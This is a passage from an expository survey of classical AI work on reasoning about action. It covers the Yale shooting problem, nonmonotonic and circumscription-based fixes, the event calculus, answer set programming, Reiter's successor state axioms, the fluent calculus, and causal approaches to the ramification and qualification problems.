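McDermott had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, but in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987) he gave up the logicist programme in AI. He rejected the views that most reasoning is deduction and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. His earlier paper with Hanks had made part of this case. They argued that one must first work out which models are sensible to get the right answer about Fred, and that the circumscription axiom that picks out those models explains nothing further. They called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations" to the actual theory. Hanks had written a program that simply worked out what persists, moving from past to future, and it concluded that the victim dies.

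Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott, his former co-author, but thought him too pessimistic about what remained of the logicist method. On Doyle's view, drawing an inference is an action, and whether it is sensible depends on what the reasoner wants as well as what it believes. A default is a preference for making a certain assumption. Researchers could still write down such preferences precisely before programming them, and Doyle wanted to keep this part of the method. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, was relieved that McDermott had not quite become a disillusioned logicist, more hostile to logic than those who had always opposed it.

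McCarthy replied that he was not discouraged and had never expected any approach to AI to be easy. He said he would keep using logic even if things were as gloomy as McDermott thought, largely because it was what he knew how to do. A better reason was that McDermott had not said what the alternative was. Most of the other replies were attempts to fix the example.

### Changes as late as possible

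The sensible model is the one with the later abnormality. Yoav Shoham called such models chronologically minimal and designed a logic around them that minimises what is known about each situation. He proved that theories of a restricted kind have exactly one chronologically minimal model. Lifschitz extended circumscription to minimise ab one case at a time, earlier cases first.

Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986), gave the preference an exact definition. He says that a fact is "clipped" at the time when it becomes false. One model is at least as good as another if each of its clippings either

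- also occurs in the other model, or
- comes after some clipping that occurs only in the other model.

Fred dies only in the first model, and the gun unloads only in the second. The death comes later than the unloading, so the first model is at least as good as the second. The second is not at least as good as the first, because nothing is clipped in the first model before the gun unloads in the second. Kautz wrote a circumscription formula for this ordering and used it to prove that Fred dies.

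He also found the counterexample now called the stolen car problem. A man parks his car in the morning, goes to his office, and infers that the car is still there. Much later he looks out of the window and sees that it is gone. If changes come as late as possible, he must conclude that it vanished just before he looked, although a thief could equally well have taken it five minutes after he parked. If instead he knows only that the car will disappear at some time, with no limit on when, postponing the theft improves any model, so there may be no best model.

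Kautz thought that assuming changes happen late often works because causes come before their effects, and that a proper solution would need a theory of causation. Hanks and McDermott cautioned that if the gunman waits several years, it is no longer sensible to assume that the gun is still loaded.

Baker and Ginsberg tested the method with a "murder mystery". Fred is alive, someone shoots at him and then waits, and at the end he is dead. The description leaves open whether the gun was loaded. The obvious conclusion is that it was, but a reasoner that puts changes as late as possible concludes that the shot did nothing and that Fred died during the wait. Preferring early changes would put his death at the moment of the shot, but it would not establish that the gun was loaded, since he might have died then for some other reason.

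### Fewer causes

In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded without a cause. Lifschitz and Haugh therefore proposed stating causes explicitly and assuming that there are no others. Lifschitz's axioms for the gun include:

- causes(load, Loaded, true)
- causes(shoot, Loaded, false)
- causes(shoot, Alive, false)
- precond(Loaded, shoot)

The last of these makes a loaded gun a precondition of a successful shot. General axioms then ensure that a successful action gives each fluent it affects the value that the action causes, and that every other fluent keeps its old value. One circumscribes causes and precond instead of ab.

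This removes the unwanted model because these predicates have no situation argument. The law that shooting causes death holds whether or not the gun is loaded on this occasion. The gun could become unloaded during the wait only if there were an additional law that waiting causes unloading. In the original version, an abnormality during the wait removed the one during the shot, so the model could still be minimal. Here the additional law removes nothing, so a model that contains it is not minimal. The method also solves the murder mystery, since a loaded gun explains Fred's death without any new causal law.

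This approach does less well when one fact depends on another. Baker and Ginsberg add a fluent Dead, with the axiom that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. Shooting should make Dead true, but no axiom lists this effect. If the gun is unloaded at the start, there is a minimal model in which *loading* it kills Fred. He is then always dead before anyone can fire a loaded gun at him, so shooting never has to cause his death. Researchers had proposed ways to exclude this model, but in 1989 Baker and Ginsberg found none of them completely satisfactory.

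Hanks and McDermott did not find descriptions of causality intuitive, and they objected on principle that nonmonotonic logic was supposed to let people write a simple, intuitive inertia axiom. This seems the weaker complaint, because "shooting causes death" is at least as natural to write as axiom 3, and it keeps the direction from cause to effect, which the implication loses.

### A situation for every combination of facts

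Andrew Baker kept the inertia axiom but required a situation to exist for every consistent combination of fluents, whether or not actions lead to it. He also let the function "result" vary during the minimisation while "holds" stayed fixed.

With only Alive and Loaded to consider, there must be four kinds of situation, including one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. A shot in that situation would kill him, so it is abnormal even if nobody ever fires it. Now suppose that waiting unloads the gun. The actual shot becomes harmless, but the possible shot at a living Fred with a loaded gun is still abnormal, so the unloading adds an abnormality without removing any. Since the function result may vary, making the wait lead to a situation in which the gun is still loaded gives a model with fewer abnormalities. Fred therefore dies in every minimal model.

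Baker and Ginsberg refined the idea by making abnormality depend on the values of the fluents and not on how the situation came about. Whether a shot is abnormal therefore doesn't depend on whether Fred and the loaded gun reached their current state by loading and waiting or in some other way. This is close to what McCarthy and Hayes meant by a situation in 1969. If situations are histories of actions, as they are for Reiter, the wait and the shot that follows it can each be abnormal on one particular path, which allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait. The revised theory also solves the murder mystery, because only a gun that was loaded at the start explains the death without a further abnormality.

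One has to be careful about which situations exist. For example, no situation should have two blocks in the same place on a table. Baker and Ginsberg used circumscription to determine which combinations of fluents are consistent before minimising anything else. They still needed the programmer to supply a complete list of the fluents that describe a situation, a requirement they called fairly restrictive.

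### The event calculus

The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, replaces situations with points in time. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a version that uses circumscription. An event may *initiate* a fluent, so that it starts to hold, or *terminate* it. A fluent is Clipped between two times if an event terminates it in between. Two axioms express inertia:

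- (Initially(f) ∧ ¬Clipped(0, f, t)) → HoldsAt(f, t)
- (Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)) → HoldsAt(f, t2)

In Shanahan's telling, the gunman sneezes instead of waiting. The effects are:

- Initiates(Load, Loaded, t)
- HoldsAt(Loaded, t) → Initiates(Shoot, Dead, t)
- HoldsAt(Loaded, t) → Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t)

A separate list gives the events: Fred is alive at time 0, and there is a load at T1, a sneeze at T2 and a shot at T3. The important step is that Shanahan circumscribes these two lists separately, and brings in the inertia axioms only afterwards. Minimising Initiates and Terminates in the list of effects gives, among other things:

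Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ (a = Shoot ∧ f = Alive ∧ HoldsAt(Loaded, t))

So a sneeze terminates no fluents. Minimising Happens in the list of events ensures that the only events are the load, the sneeze and the shot. These results, together with the inertia axioms and the assumption that different names stand for different actions and fluents, entail that Fred is dead after T3.

Hanks and McDermott's example went wrong because a program could avoid one abnormality by accepting another, and the inertia axiom connected the two. The event calculus does its minimising without that connection. Its list of effects contains nothing about Fred's survival, so minimising gives no reason to conclude that a sneeze unloads the gun.

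For the stolen car, a program would look for an event that could explain why the car is missing. If its list of effects includes theft, a theft at any time since the morning will do, and nothing favors the last moment. Shanahan also considers a gunman who spins the chamber, as in Russian roulette, which may or may not leave the gun unloaded. He adds a predicate, Releases, that exempts a fluent from inertia. The theory then correctly leaves open whether Fred survives. But it also allows the gun to switch between loaded and unloaded many times before the shot, which Shanahan acknowledges as a flaw.

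### Rules that run one way

Lifschitz pointed out in 2015 that Hanks and McDermott did not use Reiter's frame default in the Yale experiment. Their default logic version kept McCarthy's abnormality predicate and added a default that minimises it. Reiter's frame default has no such predicate, since it applies directly to the facts that persist. Most people nevertheless took Hanks and McDermott's paper as evidence against Reiter's default.

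Lifschitz is right about the history, but the frame default would not have solved the Yale shooting problem by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the example with inertia defaults and with the effects written as ordinary axioms, and still finds the unwanted extension. A program can assume that Fred stays alive through the shot, use the contrapositive of the shooting axiom to derive that the gun was not loaded, and so block the default that would have kept it loaded.

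The remedy is to write the effects as rules too:

holds(Loaded, s) / ¬holds(Alive, result(shoot, s))

This is a default rule with no justification. A program can use it to infer from the gun's being loaded that Fred is not alive after the shot, but can't infer anything about the gun from Fred's being alive, because a rule of inference, unlike an implication, has no contrapositive. Nothing then supports the supposition that the gun was unloaded, so the gun stays loaded by default, the rule applies, and Fred dies in the only extension. McCarthy had come close to this in 1986, when he observed that one must either attend to which side of the arrow a sentence is on or make the notation explicit about causes, and that a Prolog version of the blocks example gave the expected answer.

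Prolog cannot handle every set of such rules. Given "p if not q" and "q if not p", it goes round in circles until it runs out of memory. In the late 1980s Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz began to develop a semantics for rules of this kind, based on what they called *answer sets*. An answer set consists of the simple facts in one extension, such as "Bob is in the room" or "Bob is not in the room". Answer set solvers appeared in the 1990s, and they return both answers to the p and q example. Using them to represent knowledge and search for solutions is called *answer set programming*. With the predicates renamed, Lifschitz's program for Alice and Bob is:

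```
before(alice).
-before(bob).
enters(bob).

after(P)  :- enters(P).
after(P)  :- before(P), not -after(P).
-after(P) :- -before(P), not after(P).
```

Here before(P) and after(P) mean that person P is in the room before and after Bob enters, and ":-" means "if". A minus sign means that something is false, whereas "not" means only that the program has no support for it. The effect of entering is now a rule, and the last two rules are the frame default. For this program, a solver called clingo gives a single answer set:

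```
before(alice) -before(bob) enters(bob) after(bob) after(alice)
```

Alice and Bob are both in the room afterwards. A planning program can use the same rules over more time steps and have the solver choose the actions. In *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages*, a dissertation that Lifschitz supervised, Yang (2014) considers the frame problem solved by methods of this kind.

### Logic as a way of finding mistakes

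Hanks and McDermott were right about their axioms but too pessimistic about the logics. Default logic, one of the three they called inherently incapable, gives the expected answer once the effects of actions are written as rules. The failure came from minimising abnormality while writing those effects as classical implications.

Logic also made the failure visible, because "minimal model" has an exact definition and other people could check whether McCarthy's axioms had only the models he intended. Hanks's program gave the right answer about the gun, but it did so because of the order in which it happened to compute things. When Kautz turned that order into a definition, he could see why it worked for the gun, and then that it would give the wrong time for a car theft.

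Hanks and McDermott's deeper objection still applies. They argued that people judge each formalism by whether it produces conclusions they already believe, so the formalism doesn't justify those conclusions. Research after 1986 largely fits this description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists fifteen test stories, including the stolen car and the walking turkey, and a good theory is expected to get many of them right. Doing so doesn't guarantee that a new and much larger set of axioms will mean what its writer intended. If the axioms fit the restricted form of answer set programs, however, a solver can list the unwanted models, so the writer no longer has to find them by hand.

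## Solutions within classical logic

Solutions within classical logic rely on complete lists of the actions that can change a given property, such as colour. If a doormat can change colour only when someone paints or dyes it, and nobody has done either, we can deduce that it is the same colour as before. This inference needs no default, and no axiom stating that walking or carrying a box leaves colours unchanged.

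### Which actions could have caused the change

Haas (1987), in *The Case for Domain-Specific Frame Axioms*, proposed writing such lists as axioms. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea and named it *explanation closure*, because each axiom gives all the possible explanations of one kind of change. His first example, adapted from Haas, is a robot that performs one action at a time:

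∀a ∀x ∀s ((holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s))) → (a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)))

If the robot holds x before action a but not afterwards, then a was putting x down or dropping it. Suppose the robot walks across the room holding a box. If it no longer held the box afterwards, walking would have to be the same action as putting the box down or dropping it. *Unique names axioms* rule this out by stating that actions with different names are different actions, so the robot still holds the box.

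Usually only a few actions change a given fluent, but a given action leaves very many fluents unchanged. Schubert argued that if the effect axioms state every effect, explanation closure adds only about as much again, since it roughly amounts to changing "if" to "if and only if". He admitted that he could not make this claim precise, because it depends on what counts as a natural description of a domain.

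Explanation closure also works when effects are only partly known. Suppose dropping a fragile cup breaks it, only dropping can break it, and the axioms don't specify whether this cup is fragile. If the robot drops the cup, the axioms correctly imply neither that it is broken nor that it is intact. Schubert pointed out that circumscribing abnormality would imply that the cup is intact, and therefore that it was not fragile.

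According to *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996), the drawback of Schubert's axioms is that someone has to write them by hand. Edwin Pednault had started from the effect axioms instead, in *ADL* (1989), which explored a middle ground between STRIPS and the situation calculus. If the effect axioms state every condition under which an action changes a fluent, one can derive the frame axioms from them mechanically. But his method still produced separate frame axioms for each pair of an action and a fluent.

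### One axiom for each fluent

*The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter 1991) combined Pednault's mechanical derivation with axioms that, like Haas's and Schubert's, cover all actions at once. The result is one *successor state axiom* per fluent, which specifies exactly when that fluent holds after any action.

McCarthy's blocks provide a simple case. The effect axiom for painting, which holds for every block x, colour c and situation s, is:

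1. color(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c

To generalise over actions, one moves the action into a condition:

2. a = paint(x, c) → color(x, result(a, s)) = c

Next comes the assumption that painting is the only cause of a change of colour:

3. color(x, result(a, s)) ≠ color(x, s) → ∃d a = paint(x, d)

Now take any action a. If it paints x some colour d, then x has colour d afterwards, so x has colour c afterwards exactly when d is c. If it does not paint x, sentence 3 implies that the colour is unchanged, so x has colour c afterwards exactly when it had colour c before. Together, the two cases give the successor state axiom for colour:

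color(x, result(a, s)) = c ↔ (a = paint(x, c) ∨ (color(x, s) = c ∧ ¬∃d a = paint(x, d)))

The axiom for position has the same form:

loc(x, result(a, s)) = l ↔ (a = move(x, l) ∨ (loc(x, s) = l ∧ ¬∃m a = move(x, m)))

McCarthy's effect axiom for moving also had conditions. Reiter's method puts these in a separate *precondition axiom* for each action:

poss(move(x, l), s) ↔ (clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x))

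A program must check this axiom before using the position axiom, which would otherwise imply that even the heaviest block ends up on the shelf.

For a fluent F that is either true or false, the general form is:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ (γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)))

Here γ⁺ covers every condition under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ covers every condition under which an action makes F false. The derivation assumes that γ⁺ and γ⁻ never both hold.

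It is now possible to prove that a block keeps its colour when someone moves it. Let block B be red in S0, and let the action be move(B, Shelf). By the axiom for colour, B is red afterwards if and only if

move(B, Shelf) = paint(B, Red) ∨ (color(B, S0) = Red ∧ ¬∃d move(B, Shelf) = paint(B, d))

Under the unique names axioms, no move is an act of painting, so the first alternative is false. It also follows that move(B, Shelf) differs from paint(B, d) for every colour d. Since B was red in S0, the second alternative is true, and B is still red. Without the unique names axioms the proof fails, because there is a countermodel in which the terms move(B, Shelf) and paint(B, Blue) name the same action.

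With 20 actions and 50 fluents, this method takes 50 successor state axioms and 20 precondition axioms, in place of the 40 effect axioms and up to 1,920 frame axioms. The successor state axioms are also short. As Brachman and Levesque note, the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, and here that number averages less than one. The usual count is a little generous to the method because it leaves out the unique names axioms, one for each of the 190 pairs of actions and another for each action with arguments. But these axioms all follow one pattern, and a program can replace them with a check on whether two names are the same.

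Adding an action is less convenient than McCarthy would have liked. The old axiom for colour entails that only painting changes colours, so adding dyeing means replacing that axiom, not just adding a sentence. A program can generate the new axiom from the enlarged list of effects, but this step happens outside the logic, as it does with circumscription.

### Working back to the first situation

A successor state axiom is an equivalence, so a program can use it to replace a statement about result(a, s) with one about s. *Regression* repeats this until the only situation left is S0.

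Suppose someone paints B blue and then moves it to the shelf, and the question is whether it ends up blue. Let S1 be result(paint(B, Blue), S0). The question is whether

color(B, result(move(B, Shelf), S1)) = Blue

By the axiom for colour and unique names, this is equivalent to

color(B, S1) = Blue

The move no longer appears in the formula. One more step replaces the formula with a condition that is true if paint(B, Blue) = paint(B, Blue), which always holds, so the answer is yes, whatever colour B was at the start.

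Regression often leaves a condition on the first situation. In an example from *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), the question whether object C is broken after someone drops it becomes

Fragile(C) ∨ Broken(C)

which is exactly what has to be true beforehand for C to be broken afterwards.

A program can use the same method to check whether a plan can be carried out. *Lecture 1* (Soutchanski, 2025) gives a student-records example in which Bill registers for a course and then drops it twice. A student can drop a course only if enrolled in it. Regressing the precondition of the second drop yields a contradiction because the first drop ended Bill's enrolment, so the sequence is impossible.

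Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that a statement about a later situation follows from the whole theory if and only if its regressed version follows from the facts about S0 and the unique names axioms. The whole theory includes the second-order axiom that defines the tree of situations, but a program that uses regression doesn't need that axiom, so an ordinary first-order theorem prover is enough.

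The facts about S0 can be incomplete, which removes a limitation of STRIPS. In the earlier example, brick A is on B or on C, but the program doesn't know which. In Soutchanski's axioms for blocks, moving A onto D requires only that A and D are different and that neither has anything on top of it. If both are clear, the program can prove that the move is possible and that A ends up on D, without finding out where A was.

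### Why only "sometimes"

The full title of Reiter's chapter includes the phrase "a simple solution (sometimes)". According to Soutchanski, "sometimes" means that the solution covers only actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have definite outcomes. Tossing a coin is excluded because the effect "heads or tails" does not determine whether the coin shows heads afterwards. Picking up a block without specifying which one is also excluded. The method also requires the axiom writer to have already included every indirect effect in the effect axioms.

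Later versions of the situation calculus relax some of these restrictions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), for example, uses a version with continuous change to define which action in a history was the primary cause of an effect.

The assumption that the list of causes is complete is harder to relax. Eric Lormand objects in *Frame Problem* that Reiter avoids huge numbers of axioms about what does not change only by adopting implausibly bold ones. The axiom for colour is certainly bold, since it rules out fading, rust and spilt ink as causes of change. A programmer can add each of these causes after thinking of it, but until then the program will treat its wrong conclusion as proved.

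How serious this is depends on the domain. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist who worked on diagnosing faults in industrial equipment, thought the assumption reasonable for a machine with a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment. Schubert worried more about worlds with several agents. Knowing that a robot keeps hold of a box while walking is not enough to infer what people in the room are doing to the box, and he knew of no uniform way to decide which agents could affect which fluents.

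### The same axioms from circumscription

Successor state axioms give the expected result in the Yale shooting problem. The axioms for the gun and for Fred are:

- loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot))
- alive(result(a, s)) ↔ (alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)))

Waiting is neither loading nor shooting, so in every model the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills Fred. In the murder mystery, regression from Fred's death correctly shows that the gun was loaded at the start. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, Schubert (1994) applied explanation closure to about a dozen such test problems.

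McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, proved that circumscription and Reiter's axioms can coincide. She treats an action as abnormal with respect to a fluent whenever the fluent changes, and minimises abnormality while holding the facts before each action fixed and letting the facts after it vary. If there are no indirect effects, and no action makes a fluent both true and false, the minimal models are exactly the models of Reiter's axioms, at least for situations that can be reached by possible actions.

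Holding the earlier facts fixed prevents one abnormality from being traded for another, which spoiled McCarthy's version. In McIlraith's version, the wait is considered by itself, starting from a loaded gun, and the smallest change is no change. The gun is therefore still loaded when the shot is considered, so Fred's death is unavoidable.

Her result gives a precise justification for the informal step in Reiter's derivation from "these are the effects we know of" to "these are all the effects", but it does not make that step a deduction from the effect axioms. Someone still has to decide that the list of effects is complete. After that, all the reasoning can be classical.

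### Carrying everything over at once

Successor state axioms solve the representational problem, but much of the inferential problem remains. Regressing a question about one block's colour through 1,000 moves still takes 1,000 steps. A program that tracks all 50 fluents through 1,000 actions has to apply successor state axioms 50,000 times, mostly to establish that a fluent has not changed.

Schubert showed that a program can often avoid this work by keeping facts unchanged until it has a reason to doubt them, much as STRIPS does. Explanation closure makes this strategy logically sound under suitable conditions. Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) expressed the updating itself in classical logic. In the *fluent calculus*, State(s) stands for the collection of all fluents true in situation s, and the symbol ∘ joins fluents into such a collection. The order of the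 fluents does not matter, and no fluent may occur twice.

Thielscher's example is a murder. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, she drinks it, and she dies of poisoning. A witness is sure that the tea was not poisoned beforehand. The initial state is

State(S0) = Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z

where z stands for everything else that is true. All the program knows about z is that it does not contain Poisoned(Tea). The two actions have these *state update axioms*:

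- (holds(Poisoned(x), s) ∧ ¬holds(Poisoned(y), s)) → State(result(mix(p, x, y), s)) = State(s) ∘ Poisoned(y)
- (holds(Alive(p), s) ∧ holds(Poisoned(x), s)) → State(result(drink(p, x), s)) ∘ Alive(p) = State(s)

The first axiom adds a fluent to the state. The second removes Alive(p), since the new state together with Alive(p) equals the old state. No fluent may occur twice in a state, because otherwise Alive(p) could still be there after being removed. When these conditions do not hold, further axioms leave the state unchanged.

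If the milk was poisoned, the state after the nephew mixes the drink and the aunt swallows it is

Alive(Nephew) ∘ Poisoned(Tea) ∘ z

If the milk had been harmless, neither action would have changed the state and the aunt would be alive. She is dead, so the milk was poisoned. The program did not need to prove separately that the nephew survived, and it carried the contents of z through both steps without examining them. Each action takes one update, however many fluents there are, even if the description of the state is incomplete.

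Thielscher proved that his axioms express essentially the same information as successor state axioms, provided that each action has a fixed, finite list of possible effects. Detonating a bomb that destroys everything nearby does not meet this condition. The fluent calculus can describe its effects, but the program then has to work them out, so the inferential advantage disappears for that action. An action with several conditional effects may also need a separate axiom for each combination of them, so ten independent conditional effects could require 1,024 axioms. Thielscher considered this acceptable because most actions have few effects.

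Another approach is *progression*, in which a program replaces its description of the initial situation with a description of the current one after each action. This suits a robot that has been running for a long time, because it does not have to go back through its whole history to answer each question. However, the updated description can be very large or hard to express. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) addresses this problem for Reiter-style theories.

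### What an agent knows

Actions change what an agent knows as well as the world, so the frame problem also arises for knowledge. For example, looking up a telephone number should not make Ann forget where she parked. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended Reiter's solution to cover knowledge, building on earlier work by Robert Moore.

They use a relation K(s′, s), which means that in situation s, as far as the agent knows, the actual situation might be s′. The agent knows a fact in s if the fact is true in every such s′. Since K changes from one situation to another, it is a fluent and can have a successor state axiom. With preconditions left out, and with one action, sense, that reveals whether P is true, the axiom is:

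K(s″, result(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = result(a, s′) ∧ (a = sense → (P(s′) ↔ P(s))))

After an ordinary action, the agent considers possible the situations that result from doing that action in each situation it considered possible before. After sensing whether P is true, it also discards the situations that disagree with the actual one about P. The agent therefore still knows any fact it knew before, unless the action made that fact false.

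This also improves on McCarthy and Hayes's definition of knowing the combination of a safe, which counted a lucky guess as knowledge. With K, a burglar knows the combination if it is the same number in every situation he considers possible. A burglar who guesses correctly does not meet this condition, because he still considers other numbers possible. The same definition works for telephone numbers, so the theory does not need a separate function for each kind of knowledge. The definition's main fault is that it implies agents know every logical consequence of what they know, including theorems they have never thought about.

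Researchers still write new theories in Reiter's form. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses such a theory to reason about obligations in legal contracts, with S0 as the initial state of the contract. The method suits a contract better than a room full of people, because the contract's drafters can try to list every act that creates or ends an obligation.

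## Indirect effects and unforeseen conditions

A successor state axiom gives correct answers only if it covers every way an action can change the fluent. Such lists are hard to complete because some effects come about only through other effects. The *ramification problem* is how to infer these indirect effects from general laws, without listing them separately for each action. Preconditions are also hard to list, because an action can fail in ways nobody thought of. The *qualification problem* is that it is impossible to list every condition an action needs to succeed.

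Suppose a brown suitcase has a spring-loaded lid that opens whenever both latches are up. The right latch is up, and someone lifts the left one. The frame problem concerns how to infer that the suitcase is still brown, and the ramification problem concerns how to infer that it is now open. The qualification problem arises because unforeseen conditions, such as a rusty latch or a child sitting on the lid, could prevent the expected result.

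Solving the frame problem can make the ramification problem harder. Gustafsson and Doherty (1996) write in *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* that the frame problem calls for minimising change everywhere, while indirect effects require relaxing this just enough to let them happen. A program that assumes the lid stays closed because lifting a latch has no direct effect on it will fail to infer that the suitcase opens.

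### Too many effects to list

In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) gives an example in which flipping a switch turns off a light, someone in the dark walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the television implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He suggests treating whatever happens before anyone can intervene as one step. Someone could catch the chair, so its fall and what follows belong to later steps.

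Even the effects within one step can be numerous. Thielscher imagines a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Describing every outcome with STRIPS-like rules takes 2^(n+1) rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Conditional effect axioms would greatly reduce this number, since each bulb could have its own. They would not solve the other problem he raises, which is that one new law about the circuits may require rewriting the description of every action.

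Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives an example from programming. In a large C program, it is hard to work out which other pointers change when one pointer's value changes. But all pointers to the same memory location change together, and it would be much easier to state this simple law once and let the program derive the effects.

### The latch that drops

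The suitcase comes from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*. The obvious way to write its law is as a *state constraint*, a sentence that must be true in every situation:

∀s ((up(Left, s) ∧ up(Right, s)) → open(s))

One can then ask which states satisfy both this constraint and the stated effect of the action, that the left latch is up, while changing as little as possible. A state is ruled out if another permitted state changes only some of the same fluents. Starting with the left latch down, the right latch up and the case closed, there are four candidates:

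| State after lifting the left latch | What has changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| right latch up, case closed | left latch | violates the constraint |
| right latch up, case open | left latch, lid | minimal |
| right latch down, case closed | left latch, right latch | minimal |
| right latch down, case open | left latch, right latch, lid | not minimal |

Two states are minimal. In one, the case opens, as it should. In the other, the right latch drops and the case stays closed. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a program can't infer that the case is open.

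The constraint permits the second outcome because it is logically equivalent to "if the left latch is up and the case is closed, then the right latch is down". That sentence is true of the suitcase, and someone who can see only the left latch and the lid could use it to infer the position of the right latch. But it doesn't describe anything that could push the right latch down. The Yale shooting problem had a similar source, an implication that didn't represent the direction from cause to effect.

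McIlraith found the same fault in a model of a power plant. Water enters a tank if the power supply and the pump are working and the pump is on. When someone turns on the pump, there are three minimal models. Water enters the tank in one, the power supply breaks in another, and the pump breaks in the third.

One repair is to rank the fluents so that the lid changes more readily than the latches. This works for the suitcase, but Thielscher argues that some fluents have no single correct place in such a ranking.

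### Causal rules

Hayes said in 1973 that a theory of causes would be needed. His rule about connected bricks specified which objects a change might affect, but not what would happen to them. In the mid-1990s several researchers added that information by replacing state constraints with directional rules.

Lin introduced a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law for the suitcase becomes:

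(up(Left, s) ∧ up(Right, s)) → Caused(Open, true, s)

A further axiom ensures that whatever is caused to be true is true. Lin minimises Caused and requires every fluent without a cause to keep its old value. A closed case still implies that one of the latches is down, but it doesn't imply that anything *caused* a latch to be down. The right latch therefore stays up, and the case opens.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, also required changes to have causes, and McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, gives a compact version of the test. Write F ⇒ G for "whenever F is true, something causes G to be true". Let S be the set of facts before the action, including negative ones, and let E be the action's stated effects. For any proposed next state S′, let D(S′) contain the right-hand side of each causal rule whose left-hand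 side is true in S′. Then S′ is possible if it consists of exactly the simple facts, positive or negative, that follow from

(S ∩ S′) ∪ E ∪ D(S′)

Every fact in the new state must therefore follow from facts that persisted, the action's effects and the conclusions of causal rules. For the suitcase, the rule is up(Left) ∧ up(Right) ⇒ open. In the state where the case opens, the right latch stays up, the action raises the left latch, and the rule accounts for the open lid. In the state where the right latch drops, the lid stays closed and the action accounts for the left latch, but nothing accounts for the right one, so the test rejects that state.

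McCain's example of a turkey called Fred shows that a causal rule can also make an action impossible. A walking turkey must be alive. If this is written as a state constraint, making a dead Fred walk brings him back to life, because that is the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. McCain instead writes ¬alive ⇒ ¬walking. With this rule, killing Fred stops him walking. If he is already dead, nothing would cause him to be alive, so no next state passes the test and the program correctly treats making him walk as impossible.

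Thielscher's method applies the action's direct effects and then causal rules such as "up(Left) causes open if up(Right)", one at a time, until the state satisfies all the constraints. It also records which effects have occurred. This record is needed when, for example, two switches are joined by a spring so that they can't both be closed, and closing either one pushes the other open. Immediately after the direct effect, both switches are closed whichever one was pressed, so the program needs the record to determine which should open.

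Thielscher has a procedure that generates these rules from ordinary constraints, but someone must first specify which fluents can influence which others. The cause is also not always clear. In an online debate about his paper, Grünwald (1998), in *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, asked whether the suitcase is open because its latches *are* up or because somebody *put* them up. The choice affects a program's predictions. Under Lin's rule, nobody can hold the lid shut while both latches are up, whereas a rule triggered only by moving a latch would allow it. Lifschitz defended Lin's reading by pointing out that gravity, which is not an event, causes a table to press on a rug. Grünwald accepted that some causes are not events, but thought that most of the field's examples were simple enough to describe as interventions.

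McCain acknowledged another limit. Suppose one switch controls lights A and B. Whenever A is on, something causes B to be on, so "A is on ⇒ B is on" is a correct rule. The rule is good enough for predicting and planning, but a program that used it to explain why B is on might wrongly answer "because A is on".

Causal rules can often be turned into successor state axioms. If the only relevant actions are lifting a latch, lowering a latch and closing the case, the axioms for the suitcase are:

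- up(x, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = lift(x) ∨ (up(x, s) ∧ a ≠ lower(x)))
- open(result(a, s)) ↔ ((up(Left, result(a, s)) ∧ up(Right, result(a, s))) ∨ (open(s) ∧ a ≠ close))

The axiom for the lid mentions the latches' new positions, but a program can use the axiom for the latches to replace these with conditions on s. Closing the case also has the precondition that at least one latch is down. McIlraith automated this kind of translation for laws in which no fluent depends on itself through a chain of others. *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* (Lin and Soutchanski, 2011) showed that the translation is sometimes possible even with such cycles.

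### Torn pages and missing rowlocks

McCarthy and Hayes raised the qualification problem in 1969 with their plan for Ann to telephone Bill. Someone may have torn out the page with Bill's number or inked over the entry. Ann may be blind. The telephone company may have printed the wrong number, or Bill may have got his telephone too recently to be listed. The telephone system may be out of order, or Bill may suddenly be taken ill. An axiom writer could add a condition to exclude each of these difficulties, but McCarthy and Hayes observed that one can always think of more.

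McCarthy later made the same point about the rowboat in the missionaries puzzle. Rowing across a river requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Each condition added to the rule makes it harder to use, because the program must prove that the condition holds before it can conclude that the boat will cross, and it usually has no information about rowlocks. Somebody can always think of another condition, and even checking them all would not guarantee that the action succeeds. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, points out that a driver who has checked that no potato is blocking the tail pipe can't be sure that nobody puts one there while he walks round to the front door.

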